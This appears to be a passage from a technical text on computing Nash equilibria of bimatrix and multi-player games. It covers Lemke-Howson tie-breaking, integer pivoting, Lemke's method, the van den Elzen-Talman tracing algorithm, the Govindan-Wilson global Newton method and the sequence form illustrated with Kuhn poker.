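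Lemke and Howson already suggested preventing ties by changing the constants very slightly. The constant 1 becomes 1 + ε in the first column equation and 1 + ε² in the second, where ε is a tiny positive number. The ratios are then (1 + ε)/3 and (1 + ε²)/3. The second is smaller, so s₂ leaves. In general, each equation gets its own power of ε, so no two ratios can be equal. The path therefore cannot repeat a basis, and setting ε to zero at the end gives an equilibrium of the original game.

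The lexicographic rule does not require a specific value of ε. For a small enough ε, one compares the ordinary ratios first, then the coefficients of ε if those are equal, then the coefficients of ε², and so on, as one orders words in a dictionary. The tableau already contains these coefficients, because adding ε to an equation has the same effect as shifting its slack variable by ε. The rule therefore takes little extra work, as von Stengel notes, and none when there are no ties.

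The tie-breaking rule can change which equilibrium the algorithm finds. In this example, if s₂ leaves first, the algorithm takes five pivots, the third of which does not move the point, and ends at the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3. If s₁ leaves first, it takes two pivots and ends at the pure equilibrium on row 1 and column 1.

### Exact arithmetic and integer pivoting

The ratio test compares numbers that may be almost equal. If a rounding error reverses one comparison, the wrong variable leaves, some other variable becomes slightly negative, and the computation is no longer on the path used in the proof. Rounding also makes it impossible to tell a real tie from a near one. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, use exact arithmetic because Lemke's algorithm is well known to be numerically unstable.

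Exact fractions solve the problem, but a program then has to keep reducing them to lowest terms. Integer pivoting, which von Stengel describes, avoids fractions by giving all of them one common denominator. Write the row equations of the running example as

3y₁ + 3y₂ + r₁ = 1, 2y₁ + 5y₂ + r₂ = 1 and 6y₂ + r₃ = 1.

When y₂ enters and r₃ leaves, the pivot element is 6, the coefficient of y₂ in the third equation. Multiply the other two equations by 6 and subtract 3 times and 5 times the third:

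18y₁ + 6r₁ − 3r₃ = 3, 12y₁ + 6r₂ − 5r₃ = 1 and 6y₂ + r₃ = 1.

Every basic variable now has the coefficient 6. The next time this group changes, y₁ enters, r₂ leaves and the pivot element is 12. Multiply the first and third equations by 12, subtract the right multiple of the second, and then divide by 6, the *previous* pivot element. The result is

12r₁ − 18r₂ + 9r₃ = 3, 12y₁ + 6r₂ − 5r₃ = 1 and 12y₂ + 2r₃ = 2,

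so y₁ = 1/12 and y₂ = 2/12.

The division by the previous pivot element never leaves a remainder because each number in the tableau is the determinant of some part of the original data. This follows from Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of linear equations through determinants. The final 12 is det A′ from the index calculation for this equilibrium. Without the division, the number of digits could roughly double with every pivot. The division limits the numbers to the size of the determinants, which have at most about 300 digits in a 100 by 100 game with whole-number payoffs up to 100.

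### The linear complementarity problem

The slack equations have a general form. Given a square matrix M and a vector q, the linear complementarity problem (LCP) is to find a vector z ≥ 0 such that w = q + Mz is also nonnegative and, for each i, zᵢ or wᵢ is zero. For a bimatrix game, let z consist of x and y, let w consist of r and s, and set

q = 1 and M = [0 −A; −Bᵀ 0].

*Complementary Pivot Theory of Mathematical Programming* (Cottle and Dantzig, 1967) states a single "Fundamental Problem" to which linear programming, quadratic programming and bimatrix games all lead. For a linear program, the complementary pairs come from duality, because at an optimum each constraint holds with equality or its dual variable is zero.

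The formulation above has an awkward feature for a general LCP solver. Since q is positive, z = 0 is a solution, and a solver can simply return the artificial equilibrium. Costs get rid of it. Savani, in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, first turns the game into a symmetric one, in which each player may choose any of the m + n rows and columns. The payoff matrix of this larger game is C = [0 A; Bᵀ 0]. Subtracting every entry of C from a number larger than all of them gives a matrix M of positive costs. For the running example and the number 7, it is

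M = [7 7 7 4 4; 7 7 7 5 2; 7 7 7 7 1; 4 5 4 7 7; 5 3 7 7 7].

The LCP is now w = −1 + Mz. A solution z cannot be zero, because w would then be negative. If zᵢ is positive, then wᵢ is zero, so strategy i has cost 1 and no strategy has a lower cost. So z is a best response to itself once it is scaled to sum to 1. Rescaling its first m entries to sum to 1 gives x, and rescaling the rest gives y. Neither part can be zero. If y were zero, every row would have payoff 0 while some column had a positive payoff, so no row could be a best response.

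### Lemke's method

The difficulty with w = −1 + Mz is finding somewhere to start, since z = 0 no longer satisfies the constraints. Lemke (1965), in *Bimatrix Equilibrium Points and Mathematical Programming*, adds one more variable, z₀, with a coefficient in every equation:

w = q + Mz + dz₀.

The vector d is the covering vector. Lemke uses a vector of ones, but any positive vector works. If z = 0 and z₀ is large enough, w is positive and every complementary pair contains a zero. These points form a half-line called the primary ray. The method starts on this ray and lowers z₀ until some wᵢ reaches zero. In this first pivot, z₀ enters the basis and wᵢ leaves. The two rules of complementary pivoting apply from then on, with zᵢ entering next. When z₀ leaves the basis, it is zero, so the extra term disappears and z solves the LCP.

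A small example from Savani has the cost matrix M = [2 1; 1 3] and the covering vector d = (2, 1):

w₁ = −1 + 2z₁ + z₂ + 2z₀ and w₂ = −1 + z₁ + 3z₂ + z₀.

With z = 0, w₁ needs z₀ ≥ 1/2 and w₂ needs z₀ ≥ 1. Lowering z₀ therefore makes w₂ zero first.

| Pivot | Enters | Leaves | z₀ | (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₀ | w₂ | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | z₂ | w₁ | 2/5 | (0, 1/5) |
| 3 | z₁ | z₀ | 0 | (2/5, 1/5) |

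Scaled to add up to 1, the solution is the strategy (2/3, 1/3), against which both pure strategies cost 5/3.

The path cannot return to an earlier basis, for the same reason as in the Lemke-Howson algorithm. If ties are possible, the lexicographic rule must apply from the first pivot. Savani warns that breaking a tie arbitrarily at that point, as one textbook suggests, is incorrect.

### Paths that end on a ray

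The Lemke-Howson path lies on bounded polytopes, so each edge has a second endpoint. In Lemke's method, an edge can be unbounded. If no basic variable decreases as the entering variable increases, the ratio test finds no leaving variable. The path then follows an unbounded edge, called a secondary ray, and the method stops without a solution.

Ending in a ray is sometimes the correct outcome. The LCP with the single equation w = −1 − z has no solution, because w is negative for every z ≥ 0. Lemke's method starts at z₀ = 1, and as z enters and increases, z₀ increases with it without bound. Lemke proves that for certain matrices, the method ends in a ray only if no z ≥ 0 makes w nonnegative. These matrices include every M with zᵀMz ≥ 0 for all z, as in linear programming and convex quadratic programming. For other matrices, the LCP may have a solution even if the method ends in a ray.

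Games can fall into the second group if one writes them down carelessly. Suppose that each player has a single strategy with cost 1. Without the step to a symmetric game, the equations with covering vector (1, 2) are

w₁ = −1 + z₂ + z₀ and w₂ = −1 + z₁ + 2z₀.

The solution is z = (1, 1). However, Lemke's method starts at z₀ = 1, where w₁ leaves the basis and z₁ enters next. Raising z₁ only raises w₂, so z₁ can increase without bound. Bimatrix games do not satisfy one of the conditions of Lemke's theorem, as Lemke remarks in his paper, because the matrix has zero blocks.

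In the symmetric formulation every entry of M is positive, so there can be no secondary ray. Along such a ray, z, w and z₀ change at constant rates, and these rates cannot be negative because the variables would eventually become negative. If some zᵢ grows, then every component of w grows too because M is positive, so zᵢ and wᵢ are eventually both positive, which violates complementarity. If no component of z grows, then z₀ must grow, and every component of w grows with it because d is positive. Complementarity then forces z to be zero, so this is the primary ray, where the path began and to which it cannot return. Lemke's method with a positive covering vector therefore always finds an equilibrium of a bimatrix game in this form.

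### Lemke-Howson as a special case

Savani shows that the Lemke-Howson algorithm *is* Lemke's method with an unusual covering vector. If the missing label is k, the covering vector has −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Only the k-th equation then contains z₀:

wₖ = −1 + (Mz)ₖ − z₀.

In the Lemke-Howson algorithm, zₖ and its slack wₖ may both be positive until the end, because label k is missing. Here wₖ stays at zero and z₀ takes over the value wₖ had in that algorithm. The path ends when z₀ reaches zero. If zₖ reaches zero first, wₖ enters the basis and z₀ leaves in one further pivot. The extra variable adds one pivot if the equilibrium uses strategy k and two if it does not. In the running example with label 2 missing, the number of pivots rises from four to five.

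Lemke's method also has a geometric interpretation. If we write the LCP as −q = Mz − w, then for each i a solution uses either column i of M, with weight zᵢ, or the i-th negative unit vector, with weight wᵢ. Each set of choices spans a cone, and solving the LCP means finding a cone that contains −q. Lemke's method moves a target point along the straight line from −d to −q and tracks a cone that contains it, pivoting once at each boundary. Where cones overlap, the target may have to move backward, so z₀ can rise as well as fall.

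In this picture, the two algorithms differ only in where the target starts. A positive d puts it in the cone of all the negative unit vectors, while Lemke-Howson starts it in a cone that uses column k of M. Savani extends the method to start in any cone, so one can guess a support and continue from there if the guess is wrong. The guarantee no longer holds under this extension. For the cost matrix [4 1 3; 1 3 2; 2 2 1], starting from the cone of the second and third columns leads to a ray, even though every entry is positive.

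### Starting from any pair of strategies

Neither algorithm lets the user start the search for an equilibrium from a rough guess of what the players will do. In 1991, van den Elzen and Talman published an algorithm that does. Von Stengel and colleagues later observed that it is Lemke's method with a covering vector built from the starting strategies.

Let x⁰ and y⁰ be the starting strategies. This version keeps the payoffs u and v as variables, so it needs neither positive payoffs nor rescaling. The equations are

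Σxᵢ + z₀ = 1 and Σyⱼ + z₀ = 1,

r = u1 − A(y + z₀y⁰) and s = v1 − Bᵀ(x + z₀x⁰).

The players' current strategies are x + z₀x⁰ and y + z₀y⁰. They equal the starting strategies at z₀ = 1, where x and y are zero, and form an equilibrium at z₀ = 0. For z₀ between 0 and 1, each pure strategy has at least z₀ times its starting probability, and by complementarity only best responses have more. Since u and v can have any sign, they have no complements and never leave the basis. The first two equations keep z₀ between 0 and 1 and the strategies within bounded sets, so the path cannot end in a ray.

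On the running example, starting with both players mixing evenly over all their strategies, the path has five straight pieces:

| z₀ | Row player | Column player | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) | Row 2 and column 1 are the best responses |
| 3/4 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (5/8, 3/8) | Column 2 becomes a best response |
| 3/4 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (3/8, 5/8) | Column 1 falls to its minimum |
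| 2/3 | (2/9, 5/9, 2/9) | (1/3, 2/3) | Row 3 becomes a best response |
| 2/3 | (2/9, 23/45, 4/15) | (1/3, 2/3) | Column 1 becomes a best response again |
| 0 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (1/3, 2/3) | Equilibrium |

A different starting point can lead to a different equilibrium. From (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1), row 1 and column 1 remain best responses along the whole path, which goes straight to the pure equilibrium. Herings and Peeters give two reasons for wanting to choose the starting point. A user may have a reasonable guess about the equilibrium, and trying several starting points may find several equilibria.

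The path can also be interpreted in terms of what the players expect. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory intended to select one equilibrium of every game. Its main tool is the linear tracing procedure. Each player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the opponent will do, and plays a best response to it. The players then gradually shift weight from the prior to the opponent's actual strategy, while continuing to play best responses.

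The equations above describe this if the prior is the starting pair, its weight is z₀, and the actual strategies are x and y, each rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the row player expects an even mix and chooses row 2, while the column player chooses column 1. As the column player gives more weight to the opponent's actual choice of row 2, column 2 becomes better, and the column player switches to it at z₀ = 3/4. The row player responds by bringing in row 3. Van den Elzen and Talman proved in 1999 that the two paths coincide for generic bimatrix games. The algorithm therefore computes the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects, which is in general harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium, as a later section explains.

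If the starting strategies give every pure strategy a positive probability, the algorithm ends at a *perfect* equilibrium, one that survives some pattern of small mistakes by the players. On the last segment of the path, every pure strategy still has positive probability, and the equilibrium strategies are best responses to the slightly mistaken strategies on that segment. For example, suppose that in a 2 by 2 game both players get 1 if each chooses their first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second strategy is an equilibrium, but any chance that the opponent chooses the first strategy makes one's own first strategy better, so the path from a fully mixed start never ends there. Robert Wilson showed that the Lemke-Howson algorithm can provide the same guarantee if the disturbances in its lexicographic rule represent small minimum probabilities.

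## The global Newton method: following equilibria as bonuses are withdrawn

Lemke's method makes a hard problem easy by adding an artificial variable, then removes the variable. *A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2003) does something similar with the payoffs. It adds a bonus to each player's payoff for each pure strategy. If the bonuses are large enough, each player picks the strategy with the largest bonus, so the game has one obvious equilibrium. The method then shrinks the bonuses to zero and follows the equilibrium as it changes. It works for any number of players, and for two players it includes the Lemke-Howson algorithm as a special case. It can also find several equilibria in a single run.

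### Homotopy methods

A homotopy is a continuous change of one function into another. A homotopy method starts with an easy problem, changes it continuously into the problem of interest, and follows the solution along the way.

This can work because of a general theorem that Felix Browder proved in 1960. Nash's proof describes an equilibrium as a fixed point of a function, a point that the function maps to itself. Browder showed that if such a function changes continuously as a parameter goes from 0 to 1, the fixed points for all the parameter values together include a connected set that reaches from 0 to 1. If the easy problem, at 0, has only one fixed point, this set starts there and leads to a solution of the hard problem, at 1.

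However, a connected set can branch or widen into a surface, which a computer cannot simply follow, so each homotopy method also needs an argument that the set is a single curve. For the Lemke-Howson algorithm, this is the argument about rooms with at most two doors. Herings and Peeters describe that algorithm as a homotopy in two ways. In the first, the player receives a shrinking bonus for the strategy with the missing label. In the second, the payoffs stay the same, but the player must choose that strategy with a minimum probability that falls from 1 to 0. Govindan and Wilson's method generalizes the bonus version.

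### A bonus on row 2

In the running example, let the row player receive a bonus t for playing row 2, and let all other bonuses be zero. If the column player chooses column 2 with probability q, the three rows pay

3, 2 + 3q + t and 6q.

If t is greater than 1, row 2 is the best row for every q. The column player's best response to row 2 is column 2, so this pair is the only equilibrium. The table shows how the equilibrium changes from there:

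| Bonus t | Row player | Column player | Equilibrium of the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls to 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | |
| stays at 1 | (0, 1, 0) to (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (0, 1) | |
| falls from 1 to −1/2 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2) | at t = 0, with y = (1/3, 2/3) |
| stays at −1/2 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | |
| rises from −1/2 to 1 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) | at t = 0, with y = (2/3, 1/3) |
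| stays at 1 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | |
| falls from 1 without limit | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | at t = 0, with y = (1, 0) |

The path crosses t = 0 three times, so one trace finds all three equilibria.

On some pieces of the path, the strategies change while t stays fixed. At t = 1, rows 2 and 3 both have a payoff of 6 against column 2, so every mixture of them is a best response. Column 2 remains a best response as long as row 2 has probability at least 3/5. The game with t = 1 therefore has a segment of equilibria, and the path follows it.

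The bonus t reverses direction after falling to −1/2 on the piece where the row player mixes rows 2 and 3. These rows have equal payoffs when q = (2 + t)/3, so q falls along with t. At t = −1/2, q is 1/2 and rows 1, 2 and 3 all have payoff 3. If t fell further, row 1 would be strictly better, so no equilibrium would use rows 2 and 3.

Instead, the row player starts playing row 1 and stops playing row 3. Rows 1 and 2 give the same payoff when q = (1 − t)/3. Row 3 gives no higher payoff only if q ≤ 1/2, which means t ≥ −1/2. The path can therefore continue only if t rises again.

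The game has three equilibria when −1/2 < t < 1, and only one when t < −1/2 or t > 1. At t = −1/2, two of the three merge and disappear, so a method that could only lower the bonus could not continue. In this example it would already have found an equilibrium of the original game, but in other games the bonus has to rise again before it first reaches zero. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) construct examples in which a homotopy path reverses direction exponentially many times.

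### One equation for strategies and payoffs

To follow an equilibrium numerically, we need an equation that holds at equilibria and nowhere else. Let σ be the vector of both players' strategies, with m + n entries. Let V(σ) be the vector of deviation payoffs, which lists what each player would earn by switching to each of their pure strategies. V(σ) consists of Ay and Bᵀx.

Let R(w) be the pair of mixed strategies nearest to a given vector w. It is easy to compute. For each player, R subtracts the same number from all of that player's entries in w and replaces negative results with zeros. This number makes the resulting entries add up to 1.

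If an equilibrium strategy is added to its deviation payoffs, R maps the sum back to the strategy. For example, the row player's part of the first equilibrium on the path is x = (0, 3/5, 2/5), and the three rows have payoffs 3, 4 and 4. The sum is (3, 4.6, 4.4). R subtracts 4 from each entry and sets the first, which is now −1, to zero. The result is (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is x.

Gul, Pearce and Stacchetti proved in 1993 that σ is an equilibrium exactly when R(σ + V(σ)) = σ. In an equilibrium, every strategy in the support gives the player the best payoff u, and every other strategy gives at most u. Subtracting u from σ + V(σ) therefore leaves each strategy in the support with its original probability and every other strategy with a number that is at most zero. Conversely, if R subtracts some number c and returns σ, then every strategy in the support gives a payoff of c and the others give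 at most c, so the best-response condition holds.

If an entry of the vector w = σ + V(σ) is above u, the excess is the probability of that strategy, and if it is below u, the gap is the amount by which the strategy falls short of a best response. In the LCP, the probability and the shortfall were two complementary variables, at least one of which had to be zero. Here a single number can represent both, because it cannot be above and below u at once.

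Now let b be a vector with one bonus for each pure strategy. A bonus of tb changes the deviation payoffs from V to V + tb, whatever the opponent does. The equation to follow is therefore F(w, t) = 0, where

F(w, t) = w − R(w) − V(R(w)) − tb.

It holds exactly when w is the vector for an equilibrium R(w) of the game with bonuses tb. A solution with t = 0 gives an equilibrium of the original game. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2006) explains Govindan and Wilson's method in this form.

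### Why almost every bonus vector gives a path

The method relies on a structure theorem that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. The theorem states that the set of all pairs of a game of a given size and one of its equilibria has the same shape as the set of games, which is an ordinary flat space with one dimension for each payoff. One can picture the pairs as a sheet of cloth above a floor whose points are the games. The sheet has folds, so there may be one layer above one game and three above another, but it has no holes, edges or seams, and one could pull it flat without tearing it. Predtetchinski (2009) proved the same for a much wider class of games, which may have infinitely many strategies.

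If only the bonuses vary, a version of the theorem follows directly from the equation above. Any vector w gives a pair of strategies R(w) that is an equilibrium of the game with bonus vector w − R(w) − V(R(w)). Conversely, an equilibrium σ of the game with bonus vector β can only come from w = σ + V(σ) + β. The pairs (β, σ) therefore correspond one to one with the vectors w, and the correspondence is continuous in both directions.

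The bonus vectors tb form a straight line on the floor, and the algorithm follows the part of the sheet above that line. For two players, we can see why this part is normally a curve. The vectors w fall into cells, one for each choice of supports, and within a cell the bonuses are a linear function of w. At a wall between two cells, one strategy enters or leaves a support. A curve that passes through the middle of a wall continues in the next cell.

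The curve could branch where walls meet, because two strategies change status there at the same time. These intersections have two dimensions fewer than the whole space, so the lines through zero that hit them fill a set with one dimension fewer, which has zero volume. A randomly chosen bonus vector b therefore lies outside this set with probability one, just as random payoffs give a nondegenerate game. A similar count shows that the curve does not widen into a surface while the bonuses are nonzero.

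When t is very large, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose the strategy with the largest bonus. When t is very negative, the bonuses become penalties, and the only equilibrium is for each player to choose the strategy with the smallest penalty. The curve therefore has one end at large positive t and the other at large negative t, and any other solutions form closed loops. Starting from large positive t, the algorithm cannot return to its start, so it must eventually reach the other end. If the original game is nondegenerate, it crosses t = 0 an odd number of times on the way.

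### Newton's method and Smale's global version

Newton's method is the standard way to solve a system of equations g(w) = 0. It approximates g near the current point by a linear function, solves the resulting linear equations, and repeats. If J is the matrix of derivatives of g, each step moves w by −J⁻¹g(w). The method converges very quickly from a starting point near a solution, but it may not converge from one far away, and it cannot take a step where J has no inverse.

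In 1976 Stephen Smale proposed a "global" version of Newton's method. It follows a curve along which the vector g(w) keeps its direction, up to sign, while its length changes until it reaches zero. The length may grow for a while where the local behavior of g requires it. For finding equilibria, g(w) is w − R(w) − V(R(w)). The path of shrinking bonuses is a curve of this kind because g(w) = tb everywhere on it.

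The direction of the curve follows from differentiating the equation. A small change dw in w and a small change dt in t preserve F = 0 if

J dw = b dt,

where J is the derivative of F in w. One solution is

dw = adj(J) b and dt = det(J).

The adjugate adj(J) is a matrix made of determinants of parts of J. It satisfies J adj(J) = det(J) I, where I is the identity matrix, and it exists even when J has no inverse. When each player uses a single strategy at the start, small changes in w do not change R, so J is the identity matrix and dt is positive. The bonus must fall at first, so the algorithm follows the curve in the opposite direction, with dw = −adj(J) b and dt = −det(J).

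These signs stay the same throughout the run. At a wall J changes abruptly, but the part of adj(J) b perpendicular to the wall is the same on both sides, so the direction given by the formula always points into the next cell.

In the running example, J is constant on each piece of the path:

| Supports | det(J) | Bonus t |
|---|---|---|
| Row 2, column 2 | 1 | falls |
| Rows 2 and 3, column 2 | 0 | stays the same |
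| Rows 2 and 3, both columns | 15/4 | falls |
| All rows, both columns | 0 | stays the same |
| Rows 1 and 2, both columns | −9/4 | rises |
| Rows 1 and 2, column 1 | 0 | stays the same |
| Row 1, column 1 | 1 | falls |

The bonus changes direction exactly when det(J) changes sign. At the three equilibria, det(J) has signs +, − and +, which are also the indices of the equilibria. The bonus falls through zero at an equilibrium of index +1 and rises through zero at one of index −1. Since the bonus starts above zero and ends below it, the trace finds one more equilibrium of index +1 than of index −1.

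The table also shows how the path differs from Newton's method. On the path, Newton's step is −tJ⁻¹b. When t and det(J) are both positive, this step points the same way as the path. On the piece with rows 1 and 2, det(J) is negative, so once t is positive, Newton's step points backward, toward the equilibrium the path has just crossed. Smale's curve continues to the pure equilibrium.

### Straight pieces and Lemke-Howson pivots

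With two players, V is linear, and R is linear within each cell. The path is therefore a straight line in each cell, so the algorithm can calculate exactly where it meets the next wall. At the start of the example, the row player's part of w is (3, 6 + t, 6). R gives row 2 probability 1 as long as the second entry exceeds the others by at least 1, so the first wall is at t = 1.

If only one strategy has a bonus, these jumps from wall to wall are the pivots of the Lemke-Howson algorithm, as Blum and colleagues note. In that algorithm, a missing label 2 means that the row player may play row 2 even if another row has a higher payoff. A bonus equal to the difference would make row 2 a best response. Each strategy pair on the Lemke-Howson path is therefore an equilibrium of the game with such a bonus.

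On the four-step path with label 2 missing, the first step only selects row 2. In the second step, the scaled vector y grows from (0, 0) to (0, 1/6). Since y is scaled to make the best payoff 1, the actual best payoff is 1/y₂, which falls from infinity to 6. Row 2 pays 5 against column 2, so the bonus it needs falls from infinity to 1. In the third step, the row player starts to mix in row 3 while the bonus stays at 1. In the fourth step, the column player's mixture changes and the bonus falls from 1 to 0.

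The Lemke-Howson algorithm stops at this point. It had to start again with other labels to find the other two equilibria. The bonus path continues with a negative bonus, which the Lemke-Howson algorithm does not allow because row 2's payoff would then exceed the best payoff. This negative part leads to the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2. The next part, on which t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, is the Lemke-Howson path between that equilibrium and the pure one.

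Letting the bonus become negative does not always help find more equilibria. In Wilson's 3 by 3 game, the Lemke-Howson path for label 1 leads to the pure equilibrium, so a bonus on row 1 first reaches zero there. Because the row player does not use row 1 in this equilibrium, penalizing row 1 changes nothing, and the bonus falls forever without the path reaching another equilibrium. The two mixed equilibria lie on a closed loop that the algorithm never enters with this bonus.

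Other choices of b reproduce other algorithms. Balthasar (2008), in *Equilibrium Tracing in Bimatrix Games*, proves that the global Newton method includes the van den Elzen-Talman algorithm and, more generally, the linear tracing procedure. In the equations of the previous section, the opponent's strategy is a mixture of a prior y⁰ with weight z₀ and an actual strategy with weight 1 − z₀. Dividing the row player's payoffs by 1 − z₀ does not change which row is best, and it turns the prior's contribution into a bonus of tAy⁰, where t = z₀/(1 − z₀). The same works for the column player, so b consists of Ay⁰ and Bᵀx⁰. As z₀ falls from 1 to 0, t falls from infinity to 0.

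In the running example with even mixing as the prior, the column player switched columns at z₀ = 3/4, which corresponds to t = 3. The tracing procedure ends at t = 0 with the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3. If the bonus keeps decreasing below zero, the path also leads to the other two equilibria.

Balthasar also shows that even generic games can have an equilibrium of index +1 that the van den Elzen-Talman algorithm does not reach, whichever starting pair the user chooses.

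### Rounding errors, corrector steps and the wobble

With two players, a program can follow the path exactly by computing each corner in exact arithmetic. With more players, the pieces of the path are curved, and Herings and Peeters distinguish two ways to follow it. Simplicial methods replace the problem with a piecewise linear approximation and follow that approximation's path exactly. Predictor-corrector methods, which include the global Newton method, keep the original problem but follow its path only approximately.

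A predictor step moves a short distance in the direction (dw, dt). Since the path bends away from this straight line, F is no longer exactly zero after the step, and the errors add up. Blum and colleagues therefore take smaller steps when the error grows quickly. They also stop at each wall, because J is different on the other side.

Every few steps, the program keeps t and b fixed and uses the ordinary Newton method to find a nearby w with a smaller error. Newton's method works well here because the current point is already close to a solution. This correction moves the point back toward the original path, so it does not affect the theory behind the method.

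If the correction does not help enough, Govindan and Wilson use what they call a "wobble". It leaves w alone and replaces the bonus vector with

b = (w − R(w) − V(R(w)))/t,

which makes F exactly zero at the current point. For example, suppose that the bonus vector in the running example should be (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) at t = 0.5, but the computed w corresponds to (0.01, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The wobble accepts this w and changes b from (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.02, 1, 0, 0, 0).

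Wobbles remove the guarantee of convergence, because the proof that the path cannot return to an earlier point assumes a single bonus vector b, and each wobble moves the program onto the path of a different vector. Blum and colleagues report that the program occasionally cycles, and they suggest random restarts and smaller steps. A wobble cannot produce a false equilibrium, however, because b has no effect at t = 0.

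The Gambit Project's *gambit-gnm* is based on Blum and Shelton's implementation. By default it takes 100 steps in each cell, runs a correction of at most 10 Newton iterations after every third step, and stops searching for more equilibria when t reaches −10. Users can choose the bonus vector by entering a strategy for each player, in which one pure strategy must have a higher probability than all others so that the starting equilibrium is unique. The program works with rounded numbers even for two players. In the example in its documentation, it prints one probability as 2.99905 × 10⁻¹² instead of zero.

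### Three or more players

With three or more players, the path in each cell satisfies polynomial equations instead of linear ones. The structure theorem still holds, and almost every bonus vector still gives a path to an equilibrium, but following the path takes more computation and is less reliable. The derivative of V, which for two players consists of the fixed matrices A and Bᵀ, now depends on the current strategies, and computing it takes time exponential in the number of players. Blum and colleagues reduce this time for games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others.

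Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, runs the method on a game with three players who have two strategies each. The game has nine equilibria, the largest possible number of isolated equilibria for its size. One run of the Gambit program finds seven. Two of the seven lie on the same piece of the path, where all three players mix. That piece can cross t = 0 twice only because it is curved. Since the program followed the path to its end, the two missing equilibria must lie on a closed loop for this bonus vector.

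Turocy also tries a three-player game with a continuous curve of equilibria. The program stops at t ≈ 0.000025 because the error has become too large, and it reports no equilibrium. The structure theorem guarantees that the path is regular for almost every bonus vector, but every path leads to the original game at t = 0, which may be degenerate.

Govindan and Wilson also developed iterated polymatrix approximation, which finds a starting point closer to an equilibrium. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player and receives the sum of the payoffs. A variant of the Lemke-Howson algorithm can solve these games. The method approximates the original game near the current strategies by a polymatrix game, solves it, moves toward the solution, and repeats. It may not converge, but Blum and colleagues find that it quickly gets near an equilibrium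 in practice. The global Newton method can then start from there with small bonuses, although without its usual guarantee.

An alternative is to extend the Lemke-Howson path to any number of players, as Robert Wilson did in 1971. His method first fixes the strategies of all but one player, then releases the others one at a time. Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin (2022), in *A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria*, give the first detailed description of it that a programmer can implement. They solve the polynomial equations at each corner algebraically, which keeps the results exact but limits the method to small games.

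Predictor-corrector methods long had no bound on their running time for general smooth functions, because the path can be exponentially long or come very close to a point where its direction is undefined. Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, prove the first explicit bound, for problems to which they add a small random disturbance. With high probability, the method finds an approximate fixed point with error at most ε in time exponential in the dimension and proportional to 1/ε. Their proof requires the derivative to change gradually, so the bound does not directly cover the global Newton method, where the derivative jumps whenever a strategy enters or leaves a support.

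## The sequence form: describing a game tree without listing its strategies

As described so far, the Lemke-Howson algorithm, Lemke's method and the global Newton method work on the payoff matrices A and B, which can be too large to write down for a game tree. The sequence form replaces pure strategies with sequences of moves, and no player has more sequences than the tree has nodes.

### Kuhn poker and the size of its table

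Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of poker in 1950 that has become a standard example. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, gives the rules. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes $1 and receives one card, which the opponent cannot see. The row player moves first and either checks (passes without betting) or bets $1.

If the row player checks, the column player can check too, and the higher card wins $1. If the column player bets $1 instead, the row player can fold and lose the ante, or call the bet, in which case the higher card wins $2. If the row player bets at the start, the column player has the same choice between folding and calling.

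Chance selects one of six equally likely deals, and each deal can end in five ways, so the tree has 30 leaves. Each player has six information sets. The row player has one for each card at the start and one for each card after a check followed by a bet. The column player has one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet.

With each of the three cards, the row player can bet, check and then fold, or check and then call, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies after merging equivalent ones. The column player needs one answer to a check and another to a bet for each card, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strategies. None of these can be merged, because the row player determines which of the two answers matters. Farina's *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (2023) compares this 27 by 64 table with the sequence form, in which each player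 has only 12 nonempty sequences.

The difference becomes much larger if the deck has more cards and the rules stay the same:

| Cards | Leaves of the tree | Row player's strategies | Column player's strategies | Non-empty sequences per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 100 | 243 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | 450 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,900 | about 3.5 billion | about 1.1 trillion | 80 |

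With 20 cards, the payoff table would have almost 4 × 10²¹ cells. Exponential growth can occur even without chance nodes that have many branches. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel constructs a tree with few moves at each node in which the number of strategies is exponential in the square root of the number of nodes.

### Sequences and realization plans

One way to avoid the long list is to store a single probability for each move at each information set. This is a behavior strategy, and in Kuhn poker it consists of 12 numbers per player. The trouble lies in the payoffs. Suppose that the row player has the jack and the column player the king, and that the row player checks, the column player bets and the row player folds. The probability of this outcome is

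1/6 × P(row player checks) × P(column player bets) × P(row player folds).

Two of these factors are choices of the row player, so the expected payoff contains products of the row player's variables even if the column player's strategy is fixed. The payoff is therefore not linear in those variables, and linear programming and pivoting do not apply to it.

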